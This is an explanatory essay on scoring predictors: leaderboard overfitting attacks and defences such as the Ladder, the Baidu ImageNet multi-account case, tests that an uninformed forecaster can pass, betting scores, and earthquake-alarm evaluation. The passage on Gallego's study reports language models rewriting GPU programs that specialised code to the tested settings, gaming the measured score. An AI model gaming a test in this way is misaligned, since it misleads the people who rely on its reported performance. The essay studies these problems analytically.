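A compromise is to pay everyone by score and add a small bonus for first place. In the earlier two-forecaster example, a bonus worth 0.1 points would raise a report only from 70% to 72%. But this works only if rivals' reports are spread out. If 99 rivals all report 60%, a bonus worth just 0.0002 points makes 61% the better report.

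## Learning the answers from a leaderboard

Many competitions publish a leaderboard that is updated while entries are still open. Each score helps a team improve its next entry, but it also makes the test a little less blind because it reveals something about the hidden answers.

If the scores are exact, a predictor who knows nothing about the subject can work out the answers to a yes/no test one at a time. The predictor submits a sheet of guesses, changes one answer and submits again. If the score rises, the new answer is right; otherwise the old one was. For a test with 4,000 questions, finding every answer this way takes about 4,000 entries.

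### A majority vote of random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that gains much more from the first few entries:

1. Fill in many answer sheets at random.
2. Submit each sheet and note its score.
3. Keep only the sheets that scored above one half.
4. For each question, choose the answer that most of these sheets give.

A random sheet for 1,000 questions rarely gets exactly 500 right. The sheets that the predictor keeps are right about 51.3% of the time, so on any question each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A single sheet is nearly worthless, but in a majority vote the errors of many sheets partly cancel. If three independent sheets are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time. With hundreds of sheets, even a tiny advantage per sheet can make the majority much more accurate than any one of them.

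The predictor can do better still by reversing the low-scoring sheets instead of discarding them, which turns a score of 49% into 51%. With k entries and n questions, the final sheet's visible score is then about

Φ(0.8 × √(k/n)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. While k is much smaller than n, this is close to 1/2 + 0.32 × √(k/n), so four times as many entries double the gain. For 4,000 questions, the expected scores are:

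| Entries | Changing one answer at a time | Majority vote | Majority vote, on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51% | 55% | 50% |
| 400 | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 66% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 79% | 50% |

The last column stays at 50% because the predictor selected the sheets for matching these 4,000 answers. On any other question, every sheet is still a coin toss, and so is the majority. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 determined the leaderboard. The final entry scored well above half on those 4,000 and about half on the other 8,000. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, attacked a leaderboard based on 1,000 answers and raised the visible score from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 entries, which agrees with the formula.

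### Caps, rounding and a final test set

A cap on entries has to be very low to stop this attack, because the score rises fastest at the start. On 4,000 questions, 16 entries are enough to reach about 52%. A low cap also takes away feedback that honest teams use to find their mistakes.

Rounding the scores gives limited protection. When Blum and Hardt wrote, Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, but one answer out of 4,000 changes the score by 0.00025, so the effect of changing a single answer was still visible. Rounding to whole percentages would usually hide that effect. It would not hinder the majority vote, because the sheets that round to 50% are the least informative ones. If the predictor leaves them out, its expected score after 100 entries rises from 55.0% to 55.7%.

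Kaggle's main protection is a separate final test set. Teams submit answers to all the questions without knowing which ones count towards the public leaderboard. When the contest ends, Kaggle ranks the teams on the remaining questions, where the majority vote scores no better than chance.

The public leaderboard can still do harm. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, warn that cheats might use a fake high score to discourage rivals from making a final submission, or recover the public answers and add them to their training data. Honest teams can also misread small differences in score. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives one competitor's full record from a recent Kaggle contest for language models. The entry with the best final score, 0.860, had scored 0.844 on the public leaderboard, below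 others that scored 0.852 to 0.856.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own defence, the Ladder, limits how often the leaderboard gives out new information. The organisers choose a margin η, such as 0.01, and treat each entry as follows:

1. Calculate its score on the hidden answers.
2. If this beats the team's displayed score by more than η, display the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
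3. Otherwise, leave the displayed score as it was.

The predictor now learns very little from most random sheets. Among 1,000 of them, only about seven on average beat all the earlier ones, even if no margin is required, so the predictor has about seven useful sheets for its vote.

Blum and Hardt measure a leaderboard's error by comparing the displayed score with the best true score among the team's entries so far. (An entry's true score is what it would average on fresh questions.) The error is the largest gap between the two at any point in the contest. They prove that, with a suitable margin, the Ladder's error is very likely to stay below a constant times

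(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

however cleverly the team uses its feedback. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). With 100,000 questions, going from 100 entries to 10,000 raises the majority vote's gain from one percentage point to ten, but increases the Ladder's bound by only 9%.

The cube root comes from a trade-off in choosing the margin η. The displayed score can rise only about 1/η times, so a team's feedback contains roughly (1/η) × log k bits. With that feedback, a team's score on the hidden answers can differ from its true score by about √(log k/(ηn)). Raising η reduces this error but makes the displayed score coarser, which adds an error of about η. The two errors are equal when η³ = log k/n. No method can guarantee an error much below √(log k/n), even if the team chooses all its entries in advance.

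The guarantee requires very large tests. Zheng estimates that limiting the error to 0.1 takes 1,000 questions and limiting it to 0.01 takes a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. With those included, keeping the error below 0.01 over 1,000 entries with 95% confidence takes about 15 million questions. Few competitions have that many. The Ladder may do much better in practice than its guarantee, as it did in Blum and Hardt's simulation, where the majority vote gained no more than the best of many random guesses would.

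They also re-ran a real Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 entries from 200 teams. The Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle had. In the final top ten, only the sixth and eighth entries changed places. This is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to honest competitors, but not that it prevents overfitting, because that contest had little overfitting originally.

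### Getting past the Ladder

Choosing η in advance is hard, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin automatically. The margin is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the new entry's errors and the previous best entry's.

Zheng found a way around this version. The predictor starts with a sheet that is half "yes" and half "no", and in each new entry swaps one "yes" with one "no". The new sheet differs from the old one in only two answers, so s is tiny and the margin is only about 1.4/n. If both changes are right, the score rises by 2/n, which is more than the margin, so the leaderboard displays it. A fixed margin would block such small steps.

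Chaibub Neto and colleagues found another weakness in contests with little data, which are common in medicine. They simulated 120 patients with 1,000 measurements each, none of them really related to the outcome. About a third of the patients were on the leaderboard. The attacker submitted one model for each measurement and noted which was the last to improve the displayed score. The attacker then kept that measurement, tried adding each of the others in turn, and repeated the process. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 entries, the squared error on the leaderboard had fallen to about 0.4. On the final data it would be about 1, no better than always predicting the average.

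Their repair, LadderBoot, hides which entry caused the improvement. For every entry, it scores several random samples of the leaderboard's patients, in which some patients appear more than once and others not at all, and displays the average. With ten samples, the displayed score varied enough to conceal most of the jumps, but with 100 it varied too little. An attacker could still submit the same model many times and average the results, so Chaibub Neto and colleagues advise organisers to keep a cap on entries or reject near-identical ones. They suggest that a contest that now allows three entries might safely allow 30 with the Ladder or 300 with LadderBoot.

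In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) also adds random noise to both the comparison with the previous best and the displayed score. This reduces the guaranteed error from about n^(−1/3) to about n^(−0.4). With a million questions, it falls from 0.01 to 0.004 if we again ignore constants and logarithms.

The noise also helps against a stronger version of the majority vote. A predictor who already knows the answers to some easy questions can deliberately get them wrong at first and correct them gradually, so that new random sheets keep beating the record and the Ladder keeps displaying their scores. In Hardt's simulations, noise about three times the standard error of a score removed most of this attack's gain. I calculate that with this much noise, a simple majority vote would need ten times as many entries to gain as much. But on a test with 4,000 questions, the noise would typically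 move scores by more than two percentage points, which is a lot if the leading teams are a few tenths of a point apart.

### Several accounts

The Ladder's guarantee assumes that each team has one account. Zheng shows that with M accounts, the bound becomes a constant times (M log k/n)^(1/3), so eight accounts double it. If a predictor opens a new account for every entry, the Ladder gives no more protection than an ordinary leaderboard, because it always displays an account's first score.

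A predictor can still learn the answers when a leaderboard hides the scores and shows only exact ranks. With two accounts, it can submit a guess from one and the same guess with one answer changed from the second, then see which ranks higher. It continues from the lower-ranked account, changing one answer at a time until that account overtakes the other. Repeating this eventually gives it a perfect score. Zheng therefore recommends showing teams with similar scores as tied. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each rank instead of each team, which doesn't require knowing who owns which account.

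In 2015 the organisers of the ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had broken the limit of two entries a week. According to ImageNet (2015), the team used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, when the limit allowed about 48 entries. Over five days in March, the team submitted more than 40 times.

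The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. The test had 100,000 images, so the standard error of a score near 5% is about 0.07 percentage points. Luck would lower the best score among 200 equally good, independent entries by about 0.18 points, which is most of Baidu's lead over Google. But versions of one system tend to fail on the same images. If their scores had a correlation of 0.9, luck would lower the best score by only about 0.06 points. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) makes a similar adjustment for language models and suggests that testing 27 related versions, as Meta did before releasing Llama 4, may call for the same correction as testing 5 to 19 independent ones.

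Extra entries offer a second advantage besides the chance of a lucky score. The organisers pointed out that the team could have used the test scores to decide which methods to develop further. They said its results were not directly comparable with those of other teams, and asked it not to enter for 12 months. The team apologised for exceeding the limit. AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015) reported that Baidu had dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, who denied breaking any rules.

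### Why ordinary competitors overfit so little

Kaggle's public leaderboards have rarely become badly misleading, although theory suggests that popular ones should. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries. The two scores generally rose together. If teams had been fitting the public answers, their public scores would have kept rising while their final scores stalled. Even among the best entries, possible overfitting usually accounted for a difference of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

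Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had public scores that were noticeably too high on average. Roelofs and colleagues attribute this to small test sets (one public set had only 90 examples) or to public and final questions that differed in kind. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

The largest of these competitions had 35,247 entries and 249,344 public examples. If a single attacker had used all those entries for a majority vote on yes/no answers, its visible score would have reached about 62% without any knowledge of the subject. Ordinary competitors behave differently in several ways:

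- They submit real models, which tend to make the same mistakes. Each new score therefore reveals less about the answers than the score of a random sheet would.
- They mostly build on clear improvements and ignore small ones. Blum and Hardt point out that a team doing this is in effect running the Ladder on itself.
- They know that the final test set decides the prize, so a fake public score wins them nothing.

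Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable. They can't settle this with their data, because Kaggle already limited how often teams could submit entries and kept a separate test set for final scoring. The study shows that leaderboards work well for ordinary competitors under these rules. It provides much less evidence about contests without them, or contests in which the visible score itself brings money or prestige.

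### Language models and hidden test sets

A final test set stays blind only if organisers don't keep reusing it. The ARC competitions, which test AI systems on visual puzzles, used the same 100 hidden tasks from 2020 to 2024. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that participants had received about 10,000 scores on them. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) warns that teams could learn what the hidden tasks were like by watching which changes to their programs raised the score. A majority vote of random guesses would not work here, because the answers are coloured grids with far too many possibilities.

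The organisers have since split the hidden tasks into one set of 120 for the live leaderboard and another 120 for the final scores (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The leaderboard tasks might leak because testers send them to AI companies' servers. In the newest version, the public tasks are mainly a demonstration and deliberately leave out some of what the private ones test (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). ARC Prize also tells developers not to use its evaluations as a development tool. It watches for scores on the hidden leaderboard tasks catching up with scores on the public ones, which could mean that the hidden tasks have leaked. This is weak evidence of a leak, since the gap would also narrow if a system became good enough to solve nearly everything.

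When organisers can easily generate new questions, they can avoid reusing old ones. The forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question* describes a contest on the platform AIcrowd in which each team chooses up to two entries and the organisers re-run them on newly generated cases.

Language-model leaderboards often show a score for each of several tasks, which gives an attacker more information. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, adapted the majority vote to four such benchmarks. They created thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigns each question to one of two existing models. They then combined the successful routers by majority vote into a final router that had learned which model to use for each test question.

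They compared two kinds of restricted feedback. One showed an overall score only when it set a new record. The other showed a router's task scores unless an earlier entry was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The final router came first on the reused questions in 49% of trials on average with overall records, and in 95% with task scores. It never came first on the held-out questions.

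The Ladder protects a single ranking because few entries can set a new record. With several tasks, more entries can set records, because one can be best at mathematics, another at translation, and another when both count equally. Allouah and Duchi prove that the number of questions needed for reliable scores can grow exponentially with the number of tasks, until it reaches a level proportional to √k. Requiring new records to win by a margin helps, but less than it does for a single score. On one benchmark, a required improvement of more than half a percentage point still left false winners in 67% of trials with task scores and 8% of trials with overall scores. These attacks used at least 2,048 entries, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

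Automated development can fit a test without anyone intending it. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three language models repeatedly rewrite programs for graphics chips, keeping each change that raised a measured score. The instructions asked for programs that worked in general, and nobody told the models to exploit the test. Of 53 improvements, 16 failed to carry over to a setting not used to select them. Two of these were harmless, because the hardware left no room for a gain, but most of the others came from code specialised for the tested settings. One program scored eight times as high as the original on those settings but 10% lower than the original on the new one.

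## Tests an ignorant predictor can pass, and scoring by bets

A leaderboard compares predictors with each other. Often, though, a judge has only one predictor to assess, such as a consultant who gives a daily probability of rain, and has to decide from her record whether she knows anything. An ignorant predictor can pass a surprisingly wide range of the pass-or-fail tests a judge might use for this, where the standard is one that a real expert would almost certainly meet.

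### Calibration without knowledge

The simplest test compares the average forecast with how often it rained. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a way to pass it with no knowledge of the weather. The forecaster keeps a running total of her forecasts minus the outcomes, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. She forecasts a 100% chance of rain when the total is negative, 0% when it is positive, and 50% when it is zero. After the first day, this means predicting with complete certainty that each day will be like the one before. The total is then always 0.5 or −0.5, so after 100 days her average forecast is only half a percentage point from the true frequency.

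Calibration is a stricter standard. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she says 70%, about 20% when she says 20%, and so on for every probability she uses. The recipe fails this test wherever the weather is changeable, because it doesn't rain every time the forecast is 100%. In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) measures the calibration error by grouping the days by forecast, taking the gap between the forecast and the frequency of rain in each group, and averaging the gaps over all days.

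No forecaster who follows a fixed rule can be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) repeats an argument for this, in which a rainmaker who knows the rule makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps the day dry otherwise. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points.

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can get round this by choosing her forecasts partly at random. Given enough days, she can make her calibration error as small as she likes, whatever the weather. This works even if the rainmaker knows her method and all her past forecasts, because he can't predict her next random choice.

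Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. On the days when she said 40%, it has rained three more times than that forecast implies, and on the days when she said 50%, three fewer times. She now tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50%.

- If it rains, the excess in the 40% group grows by 0.6 or the shortfall in the 50% group shrinks by 0.5. On average, the total mismatch grows by 0.05.
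- If it stays dry, the excess shrinks by 0.4 or the shortfall grows by 0.5. The average growth is again 0.05.

The rainmaker's choice therefore makes no difference, and growth of 0.05 a day corresponds to a calibration error of only 5%. She can always find two neighbouring forecasts like these, or a group with no mismatch, because the 0% group can't have too little rain and the 100% group can't have too much. (A full proof needs more care when the mismatches are small.)

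Hart proves that N³ days are enough to reduce the expected error to 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 10% and a million days for an error of 1%. Hart says Foster and Vohra had trouble publishing their result because several journals replied that it could not be true.

Calibration still helps people who use forecasts, since they can take a stated 70% at face value. But it is weak evidence of knowledge, and a proper score such as the Brier score better distinguishes an informed forecaster from one who is merely calibrated.

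### Sandroni's theorem

A judge might hope to find a cleverer test. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that a very large class of tests has the same weakness. Suppose that a test

- reaches its verdict after a fixed number of days,
- uses only the outcomes and the forecasts that the predictor actually made, and
- passes a true expert, who announces the real probabilities, at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are.

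Then an ignorant predictor can randomize her forecasts so that she passes the test with a probability as close to 95% as she likes, whatever sequence of outcomes occurs.

The proof treats the test as a game between the predictor and the rainmaker:

1. The rainmaker chooses a plan for the weather, which may include random choices. The predictor chooses a method of forecasting, which may also be random. She wins if she passes the test.
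2. Suppose she knew the rainmaker's plan, including the probabilities he uses. She could announce those probabilities each day. This would make her a true expert, so she would pass at least 95% of the time.
3. She therefore has a good reply to every plan, although she may need a different reply for each.
4. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers two-player games in which each side has a finite number of options and may choose among them at random. If a player can win at least 95% of the time against every plan that she knows, she also has a single random strategy that wins at least 95% of the time against every plan, without knowing which one she faces.
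5. An ignorant predictor can use that strategy. It works even against a plan that fixes the weather for every day in advance, so it works on every sequence.

Step 4 is the surprising one, but a simpler game works the same way. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if they match. If she knows that her opponent shows heads 70% of the time, she can win 70% of the time by always showing heads. Whatever his habits are, knowing them lets her win at least half the time. She can also win half the time without knowing them, by tossing a fair coin. In the forecasting game, an ignorant predictor can guarantee a 95% chance of passing, because the judge has promised to pass every expert at that rate.

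(Forecasters can choose any probability between 0 and 1, so their options are not really finite. Sandroni used a more general minimax theorem to deal with this.)

A test that must pass every expert can't require forecasts to be informative, because an expert may truthfully say that every day is a coin toss. A competition doesn't have to pass every expert, so it can decline to reward someone who says 50% every day, even if nobody could do better.

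The theorem also has practical limits. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, note that such proofs show that a cheating method exists but not how to construct it. The predictor also has to know the test. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no random method can pass all such tests at once. However, choosing the test at random doesn't help the judge if the predictor knows the probability of each test. Waiting longer doesn't help either, since Shmaya extended the theorem to tests that use an endless record.

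### Asking for the whole theory in advance

A judge can avoid the theorem's result by asking for a complete theory at the start instead of only daily forecasts. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) requires the predictor to state the probability of rain after every possible history, including histories that never happen. A theory covering ten days needs 1,023 probabilities, and one covering 30 days needs more than a billion.

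Their test uses an endless list of weather sequences, but a version with just one, "dry for ever", shows how it works. Every theory implies some probability that the first t days are both dry and followed by rain at some later time. This probability shrinks towards zero as t grows. The judge finds the first t for which it is below 1%, and rejects the theory if the first t days are dry and it rains at any time after that. A true theory therefore fails less than 1% of the time.

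An ignorant predictor can choose her theory at random, but each theory has its own t. Some day is late enough that t has passed for 99% of her possible theories. If the first rain falls after that day, she fails with at least 99% probability. The judge needs the whole theory because t depends on the chance of rain the predictor would forecast after further dry days, and daily forecasts reveal that too late.

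The guarantee is weak, however. In this simplified version, a predictor who knows nothing can't fail if it rains in the first week. The full test can reject her after any opening stretch of weather, but the sequences that make her fail may still be very unlikely. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant expert will probably fail, and they don't recommend using the test.

### Restricting what the data can be like

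The judge can also restrict the theories she will consider. Suppose everyone agrees that the data come from tosses of one coin with a fixed bias, and the expert has to name the bias. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) proposes passing the expert if her theory gave the actual data a higher probability than an average over the permitted theories did.

If 60% of 10,000 tosses land heads and the test uses an average that treats all biases as equally likely, a stated bias passes only if it lies between about 58.5% and 61.5%. A predictor who knew the true bias would pass about 99.7% of the time, while one who picked a bias at random would pass about 3% of the time.

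Pomatto proves that such a test exists exactly when some average of the permitted theories can be distinguished almost perfectly from each of them. This holds for coins with a fixed bias, because an average over many biases doesn't behave like any single coin. But the permitted theories may not include the true one. If only fixed biases are permitted and the coin's bias drifts over time, an expert who knows this can't report it.

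A slightly looser restriction is that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence depends only on how many heads it contains. Someone could then have drawn the coin's bias at random before the first toss. An expert may truthfully say that every bias was equally likely, and an ignorant predictor can say the same. Sandroni and Shmaya show that under this restriction an ignorant predictor can again cheat every finite test that reliably passes experts, however long the test is. They construct a test that works, but it needs an infinite record, which reveals the coin's exact bias and exactly what the predictor claimed about it.

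### Informed rivals and contracts

A judge can compare two predictors by checking which one gave the actual outcomes a higher probability. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening each day, and one predictor says 70% while the other says 50%. After 100 days, the first will typically have given the actual sequence of outcomes a probability about 3,700 times as high as the second did.

Comparing two predictors identifies an expert only if at least one of them is informed. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, cite earlier work showing that two ignorant predictors can both pass a comparative test. If neither is informed, one may still score higher by luck. *On comparison of expert* (2017) allows a third verdict, that the test can't tell the two apart, and requires that a test never rank the other predictor above one who has the correct model.

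Barreras and Riascos use a contract to make ignorant predictors stay away. It pays a predictor the amount by which her Brier score beats her rival's, plus a small bonus. An informed predictor expects to gain at least the bonus, because the Brier score is proper. Now suppose an ignorant predictor thinks the true probability could be either 30% or 70%. Her safest report is 50%, but if her rival knows the truth she expects to lose by 0.2² = 0.04. With a bonus of 0.02, her worst case is a loss of 0.02, so she declines. (The formula in the paper would set the bonus at 0.08, which is too large, since she could then say 50% and expect to gain at least 0.04.)

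The contract works even for a single event, but only if ignorant predictors judge it by the worst case and think their rival might be informed. Two ignorant predictors who agreed to give the same forecast would both collect the bonus.

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, September 2026) suggests a different way to tell experts from charlatans, based on experts' ability to find things out. Suppose a drug trial has a 75% chance of success under one theory and a 25% chance under the other. An expert can run a $5 pilot study that points to the right theory 75% of the time. The contract pays the signer $45. The signer then names the outcome he considers less likely and pays $100 if it happens.

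A charlatan who thinks the two theories equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so he expects to lose $5. An expert with the same initial belief can run the pilot study, which cuts his chance of paying to 37.5%. After the cost of the study, he expects to gain $2.50. If the expert couldn't run a study, the contract would have to pay at least $50 to attract him, and the charlatan would then sign too.

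The contract deters only charlatans who realise how little they know. One who is 80% sure of the first theory thinks the trial has a 65% chance of success, so he expects to gain $10 by signing. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter charlatans with every possible belief.

### Betting against a reference forecast

A verdict of pass or fail ignores how well the predictor did. In an example from Pomatto, a reference forecast gives each of ten days a 50% chance of rain, and a predictor passes if she gave the actual sequence a higher probability than the reference did. She picks one of the 1,024 possible sequences at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. She passes unless the excluded sequence happens, so her chance of passing is 99.9%. But when she passes, the probability she gave the actual sequence is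 only 1,024/1,023, or about 1.001, times the reference's.

A betting score measures this factor. The predictor starts with one unit of play money and bets at odds set by the reference forecast. If the reference gives rain a probability of r, she can pay r for a ticket that is worth one unit if it rains. Suppose she puts a share p of her money on rain and the rest on a dry day. Her capital is then multiplied by

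p/r if it rains, and (1 − p)/(1 − r) if it doesn't.

If the reference forecast is 50% and she bets 70% of her money on rain and the rest on no rain, she ends the day with 1.4 times what she had if it rains and 0.6 times if it doesn't. After many days, her capital equals the probability her forecasts gave to the whole sequence, divided by the probability the reference gave it. The predictor in Pomatto's example would finish with either 1.001 units or nothing.

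If the reference is right, the average multiplier is

r × p/r + (1 − r) × (1 − p)/(1 − r) = 1,

so no way of betting makes money on average. This also limits how often she can get rich by luck. Suppose she plans to stop as soon as she has 1/a units, and let x be her chance of ever getting there. Her average final capital is at least x × 1/a, but in a fair game it can't exceed the one unit she started with. Therefore x/a ≤ 1, and

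chance of ever reaching 1/a units ≤ a.

Her chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, and of ever reaching 1,000, at most 0.1%. The mathematician Jean Ville proved this in 1939 and called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) treats the gambler's capital as a direct measure of the evidence against the reference.

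The bound holds however she bets and whenever she stops, as long as she never borrows. By contrast, if a judge repeated an ordinary test at the 5% level after each day, someone with no skill would eventually pass.

A predictor who correctly gives a probability of 70% when the reference gives 50% multiplies her capital by about 1.086 a day in the long run, so she reaches 20 units after about 36 days. The logarithm of her capital is her lead over the reference in the logarithmic score, so honest forecasts give the fastest long-run growth. If she only wants to reach 20 units once, she could bet everything on an event with a 5% chance. This succeeds 5% of the time, which is the maximum under the bound.

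### Why a split stake gains nothing

An ignorant predictor might try shotgun prediction, betting on everything. Suppose exactly one of 100 outcomes will happen and the reference gives each a 1% chance. She opens 100 accounts, puts 0.01 units in each, and bets each account on a different outcome. One account grows a hundredfold, to one unit, and the other 99 end up empty. She still has one unit in total, the same as when she started, although she could show people just the winning account.

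If she treats each account as if it had started with a full unit, the winner holds 100 units and seems to have beaten odds of 100 to 1. The judge can correct this in two ways:

- Average all the accounts. In the example, the average is 100/100 = 1, so there is no gain. If the reference is right, the chance that the average ever reaches 20 units is still at most 5%.
- Divide the best account by the number of accounts. This is stricter, because the result can never be larger than the average. With 100 accounts, the best one needs 2,000 units to count as 20.

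Either correction works even if the accounts make similar bets, so the judge doesn't have to estimate how closely related they are. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) describes averaging as a way of hedging across several strategies. The delay for a skilled predictor is modest. If one of her 100 accounts correctly gives a probability of 70% against a reference of 50%, it needs about 56 extra days to make up for division by 100. But the judge still needs a complete register of the accounts.

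### Earthquake alarms

Earthquake predictors often issue alarms, which are predictions that a large earthquake will strike a certain region within a certain time. Anyone can score hits by declaring many alarms in places where earthquakes are common. Judges therefore need to compare the number of hits with the number expected by chance.

*Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis* (Molchan and Romashkova, 2010) assesses M8, a method that updates its alarms every six months for circles 668 kilometres in radius. Between 1992 and 2009, its alarms caught 10 of the 18 earthquakes with magnitudes from 8.0 to just under 8.5. But the alarms covered places and times in which about 32.5% of such earthquakes would be expected, so random alarms with the same coverage would have caught about six on average, and ten or more about 3.7% of the time. With coverage at the upper estimate of 35.4%, that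 chance would rise to 6.4%.

M8 does less well when scored by bets. Suppose a bettor using M8 had put a fixed share of their capital on "inside the alarm" for each earthquake and the rest on "outside", at odds based on 32.5%. Even with the best share, which nobody could have known in advance, one unit would have grown to only 7.5. A bettor who divided the first unit evenly among all possible shares would have finished with about 2.1. The method may well contain some information, but 18 earthquakes are too few to establish that by this standard.

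The gambling score, which the seismologists Zhuang and Zechar developed, gives more points for unlikely successes. A predictor stakes one point on each alarm. If the reference probability of an earthquake is p, a hit earns (1 − p)/p points and a false alarm loses the staked point. A hit therefore earns nine points when p is 10%, but only 1/9 of a point when p is 90%. Someone who gets nine hits from ten alarms at 90% gains nothing, because the hits earn one point in total and the false alarm loses one.

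The score adds up winnings from a fresh point each time, so the bound for a single growing unit doesn't apply to it directly. Judges should also count the points staked. If a predictor splits an alarm with a 20% chance into four smaller ones with about a 5% chance each, her net gain from a hit is 16 points instead of four. But she has staked four points instead of one, so her gain per point is the same.

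### Betting against each other

Fixed odds need a reference forecast, and seismologists often disagree about what it should be. A later version of the gambling score avoids this by having the forecasters bet against each other, as in parimutuel betting at a racecourse, where the winners share the pool. If forecaster i gives an event the probability pᵢ, and the average forecast is m, her score is

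pᵢ/m − 1 if the event happens, and (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − m) − 1 if it doesn't.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, proved that this score is improper when three or more forecasters take part. If the true probability is q, forecaster i's expected score is

(pᵢ − m)(q − m) / (m(1 − m)).

Suppose the true probability of an earthquake is 10%, and three forecasters say 5%, 10% and 20%. The average is 11.7%, and their expected scores are 0.011, 0.003 and −0.013. The forecaster who says 5% has an expected score about four times that of the forecaster who is exactly right. The third forecaster bets too much on the earthquake, so bets against it pay too well, and whoever bets most heavily against it has the highest expected score. In general, the score favours forecasts on the opposite side of the true probability from the average forecast.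 Serafini and colleagues show that the range of wrong forecasts that beat the right one grows with the number of forecasters.

With only two forecasters, the score is proper, and the one closer to the true probability has the higher expected score. But researchers have also used it to rank several models by comparing each one separately with the same reference, which makes it improper again. If the true probability of an earthquake is 0.1% and the reference forecast is 0.4%, a model that gives a probability of zero has a higher expected score than one that correctly gives 0.1%.

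Serafini and colleagues give an example with 10,000 map cells, each with a 0.1% chance of an earthquake. They compare the correct model with one that gives a third of that probability, using a reference model that gives five times the correct probability. They prefer a model only when the results are clear enough to rule out chance. Under this rule, the parimutuel score wrongly favors the low model 33% of the time and favors the correct one less than 0.01% of the time. If the two models bet directly against each other, or are judged by the Brier or logarithmic score, the correct model is preferred only when more than 12 cells have earthquakes, and the low model only when fewer than two do. The expected number under the correct model is ten, so there is usually too little data to choose.

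### When the reference forecast is poor

The error bound for betting at fixed odds holds only if the reference is right. Suppose the reference always gives an event a 10% chance, but the event happens 20% of the time. A predictor who says 20% every time will typically reach 20 units after about 67 occasions, although she can't tell one occasion from another. Her capital is good evidence that the reference is wrong, but not that she can predict individual earthquakes.

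Even a shotgun predictor can profit if the reference probabilities are too low. Suppose exactly one of 100 outcomes must happen, but their reference probabilities add up to only 80%. She can split one unit across all the outcomes in proportion to those probabilities and get back 1.25 whichever one happens. If the reference instead overestimates the risk, successful alarms pay too little, so a skilled predictor may look ordinary.

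The gambling score is especially sensitive to such errors because it gives so much credit for rare successes. When Molchan and Romashkova changed the reference probability for one of M8's successful alarms from 15% to 5%, the chance of doing as well by luck fell from 4.75% to 0.95%. They also recalculated all the probabilities from a catalogue of only 63 large earthquakes, which lowered the figure to 0.85%. With a simple count of hits, the same recalculation lowered the chance only from 3.7% to 3.2%, because the count is tested using just the share of expected earthquakes inside the alarms. That share stays the same if a catalogue overstates every rate by the same factor.

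For earthquake alarms, it therefore seems safer to rely on the share of expected earthquakes than on a separate probability for each alarm. Organisers should also fix the reference before the test begins and choose the best public forecast, so that nobody earns credit for knowing what seismologists already know. If several references are plausible, organisers can run a separate betting game against each and count only the predictor's lowest capital. If they did this for M8 with both estimates of its coverage, even the best share would leave it with 4.5 units instead of 7.5.

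## When the predictor is more capable than its judges

Most of the tricks described so far help a predictor who knows little look well informed. AI systems raise a different problem, because the best now forecast about as well as the best people, and so better than most of their judges.

### How well AI systems forecast

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and programs that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). An AI system had come third in the spring Cup, according to de Neufville, who works with the company that built it (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

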